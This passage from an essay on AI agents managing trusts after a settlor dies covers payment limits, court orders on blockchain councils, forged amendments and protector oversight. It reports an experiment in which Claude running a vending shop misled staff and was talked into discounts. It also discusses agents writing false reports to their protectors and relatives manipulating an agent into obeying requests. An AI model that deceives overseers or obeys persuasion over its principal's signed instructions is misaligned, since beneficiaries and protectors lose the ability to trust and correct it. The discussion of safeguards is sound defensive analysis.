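A human trustee who misreads an instruction might make one bad payment before somebody complains, whereas an agent with free access to the account could send all $10 million in a hundred payments before the protector read the first alert. Even specialist overseers need time to respond. In October 2025, Arbitrum's Security Council repaired a flaw about two hours after being notified of it, according to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). Another repair, in May 2026, took almost three days. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) places that flaw in a contract in Arbitrum's own governance system. No funds were at risk in either case, so the council might have moved faster in a worse emergency.

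The best way to handle the agent's speed is to limit what it can do before anyone reviews its actions. The trust company could put $300,000 a year in a separate account and let the agent pay only three approved recipients. A mistake could then cost at most one year's payments, however fast the agent acted. Such limits work well for school fees but are much harder to set for an agent that trades the trust's investments, because delay can itself lose money.

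Courts may also have trouble reaching an agent on a blockchain. Hu and Fangting note that stopping a single rogue contract in 2016 required a contested change to the whole Ethereum network. But courts can put pressure on people who can move the money. After the Kelp theft, a lawyer for people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea tried to claim the frozen ether, arguing that it was the state's property because North Korean hackers had stolen it. The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit* reports that a federal court in New York authorised him to serve legal papers on Arbitrum DAO.

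Arbitrum's council froze more stolen cryptocurrency in October 2026, after a theft from the exchange Binance. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the proposal to return it requires compliance with any legal restraints, and mentions an injunction from a court in Abu Dhabi. Voting was due to close on December 4, and no money could move for at least 18 days after that. People who can change a blockchain's code often have to obey court orders, even though the code can run regardless of them.

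This reply fails if nobody can change the code. Hu and Fangting suggest that outsiders might then try to isolate the agent. For example, issuers of digital dollars could freeze its money, and websites could refuse to list it. That might stop an agent from paying ordinary colleges, but it would not get the trust's money back. A family that wants court protection should keep the fund in a bank or trust company and give the agent only limited access.

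The agent can also influence what the protector knows, since it may write the reports the protector reads. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to employees who asked, misled staff, and offered to deliver products in person. A later version, with another AI as its "CEO", worked better in Anthropic's offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

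Models have improved much since then, so these particular mistakes are weak evidence about an agent in late 2026. Greater ability does not remove the problem, though, because a more capable agent could also write a more convincing false report. Human trustees can mislead protectors too, and the remedy is similar. The protector should get statements from the bank, check enrolment with the college from time to time and hear from the grandchildren, all without going through the agent. A second AI could compare the payments with the instructions, but it might miss the same errors as the first, especially if both use the same model.

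A forged amendment may be the most serious risk, because an obedient agent would carry it out. Blockchain projects have suffered similar attacks. According to ENS, an attacker in 2022 borrowed enough voting power within a single transaction to take about $77 million from users of Beanstalk. In 2023, voters at Tornado Cash approved a proposal whose code looked legitimate during review but changed afterwards, which gave the attacker control of the project's governance.

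The Tornado Cash attack suggests that the protectors should sign the exact text the agent will use, not a summary of it. The software should then refuse any text that differs from the signed version by even one word. Two people should sign, using separate devices. The agent should never accept an amendment by ordinary email or chat, because a persuasive grandchild might talk a careless agent into treating a request as an instruction, much as employees talked Claude into a discount.

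An attacker could also try to replace a protector's signing key, the secret code that proves who approved a change. Arbitrum makes a council member who wants a new key wait 18 days, during which the council can block the replacement. A family could use the same delay and have the trust company phone the protector on a number it already has. Neither step helps if the real protector signs under pressure, the kind of problem the court considered in *Bates*. A valid signature doesn't show whether the person signed freely, though the notice period gives others a chance to ask questions.

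### Should anyone be able to amend the instructions?

A principal may choose an AI agent because it will not feel sorry for the grandchildren or decide that it knows better. On this view, a protector brings back the disloyalty the principal was trying to avoid. The power to amend instructions is also a target for thieves and for relatives who want more money. If the principal has thought carefully and accepted that some instructions will eventually become useless, it is hard to justify letting an outsider rewrite them.

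But someone or something still has to interpret the instructions. Hu and Fangting, drawing on earlier work that treats AI alignment as an incomplete contract, note that no set of instructions covers every event. They add that a living principal normally fills the gaps by watching and correcting the agent. Once the principal is dead, an agent without a protector fills the gaps itself.

A principal who prefers fidelity can choose a stricter rule, under which the agent stops and the money goes to a named heir if the instruction no longer clearly applies. This would suit a settlor who loved that one college and did not want to pay for any other. It would be harsh on a grandchild halfway through a degree, but the settlor would have chosen that result, and no model or protector would have to guess what the settlor wanted.

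The argument for a wider power is that the living bear the consequences. Hu and Long warn that nobody could reform an unchangeable will that had begun to harm the living. They also worry that, although one eccentric agent may be harmless, a society in which millions of dead people's agents hold property would have to live with all their instructions at once.

Suppose a grandchild becomes too ill to study and needs expensive treatment. A protector who can change only the conditions for college payments might stretch that power by counting a single online course as "enrolment", but cannot honestly use it to pay for medical care. A settlor who would want to help should expressly grant the power to pay for such care, and accept that relatives will lobby the protector to use it.

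Harm to outsiders calls for a different rule. If a dead man's agent sends his widow messages that distress her, she should be able to stop them without persuading a protector that her husband would have agreed. She never accepted his instructions, and stopping the messages takes no money from anyone else.

A settlor could also put an expiry date on the agent's authority, as ENS did for its council. The authority might lapse every ten years unless two protectors renewed it, with the trust company taking over the payments if they did not. Someone would then have to read the instructions at least once a decade. But protectors who disliked the settlor's choice of agent could remove it by doing nothing, so this is a poor rule for a settlor who trusted the software more than the people.
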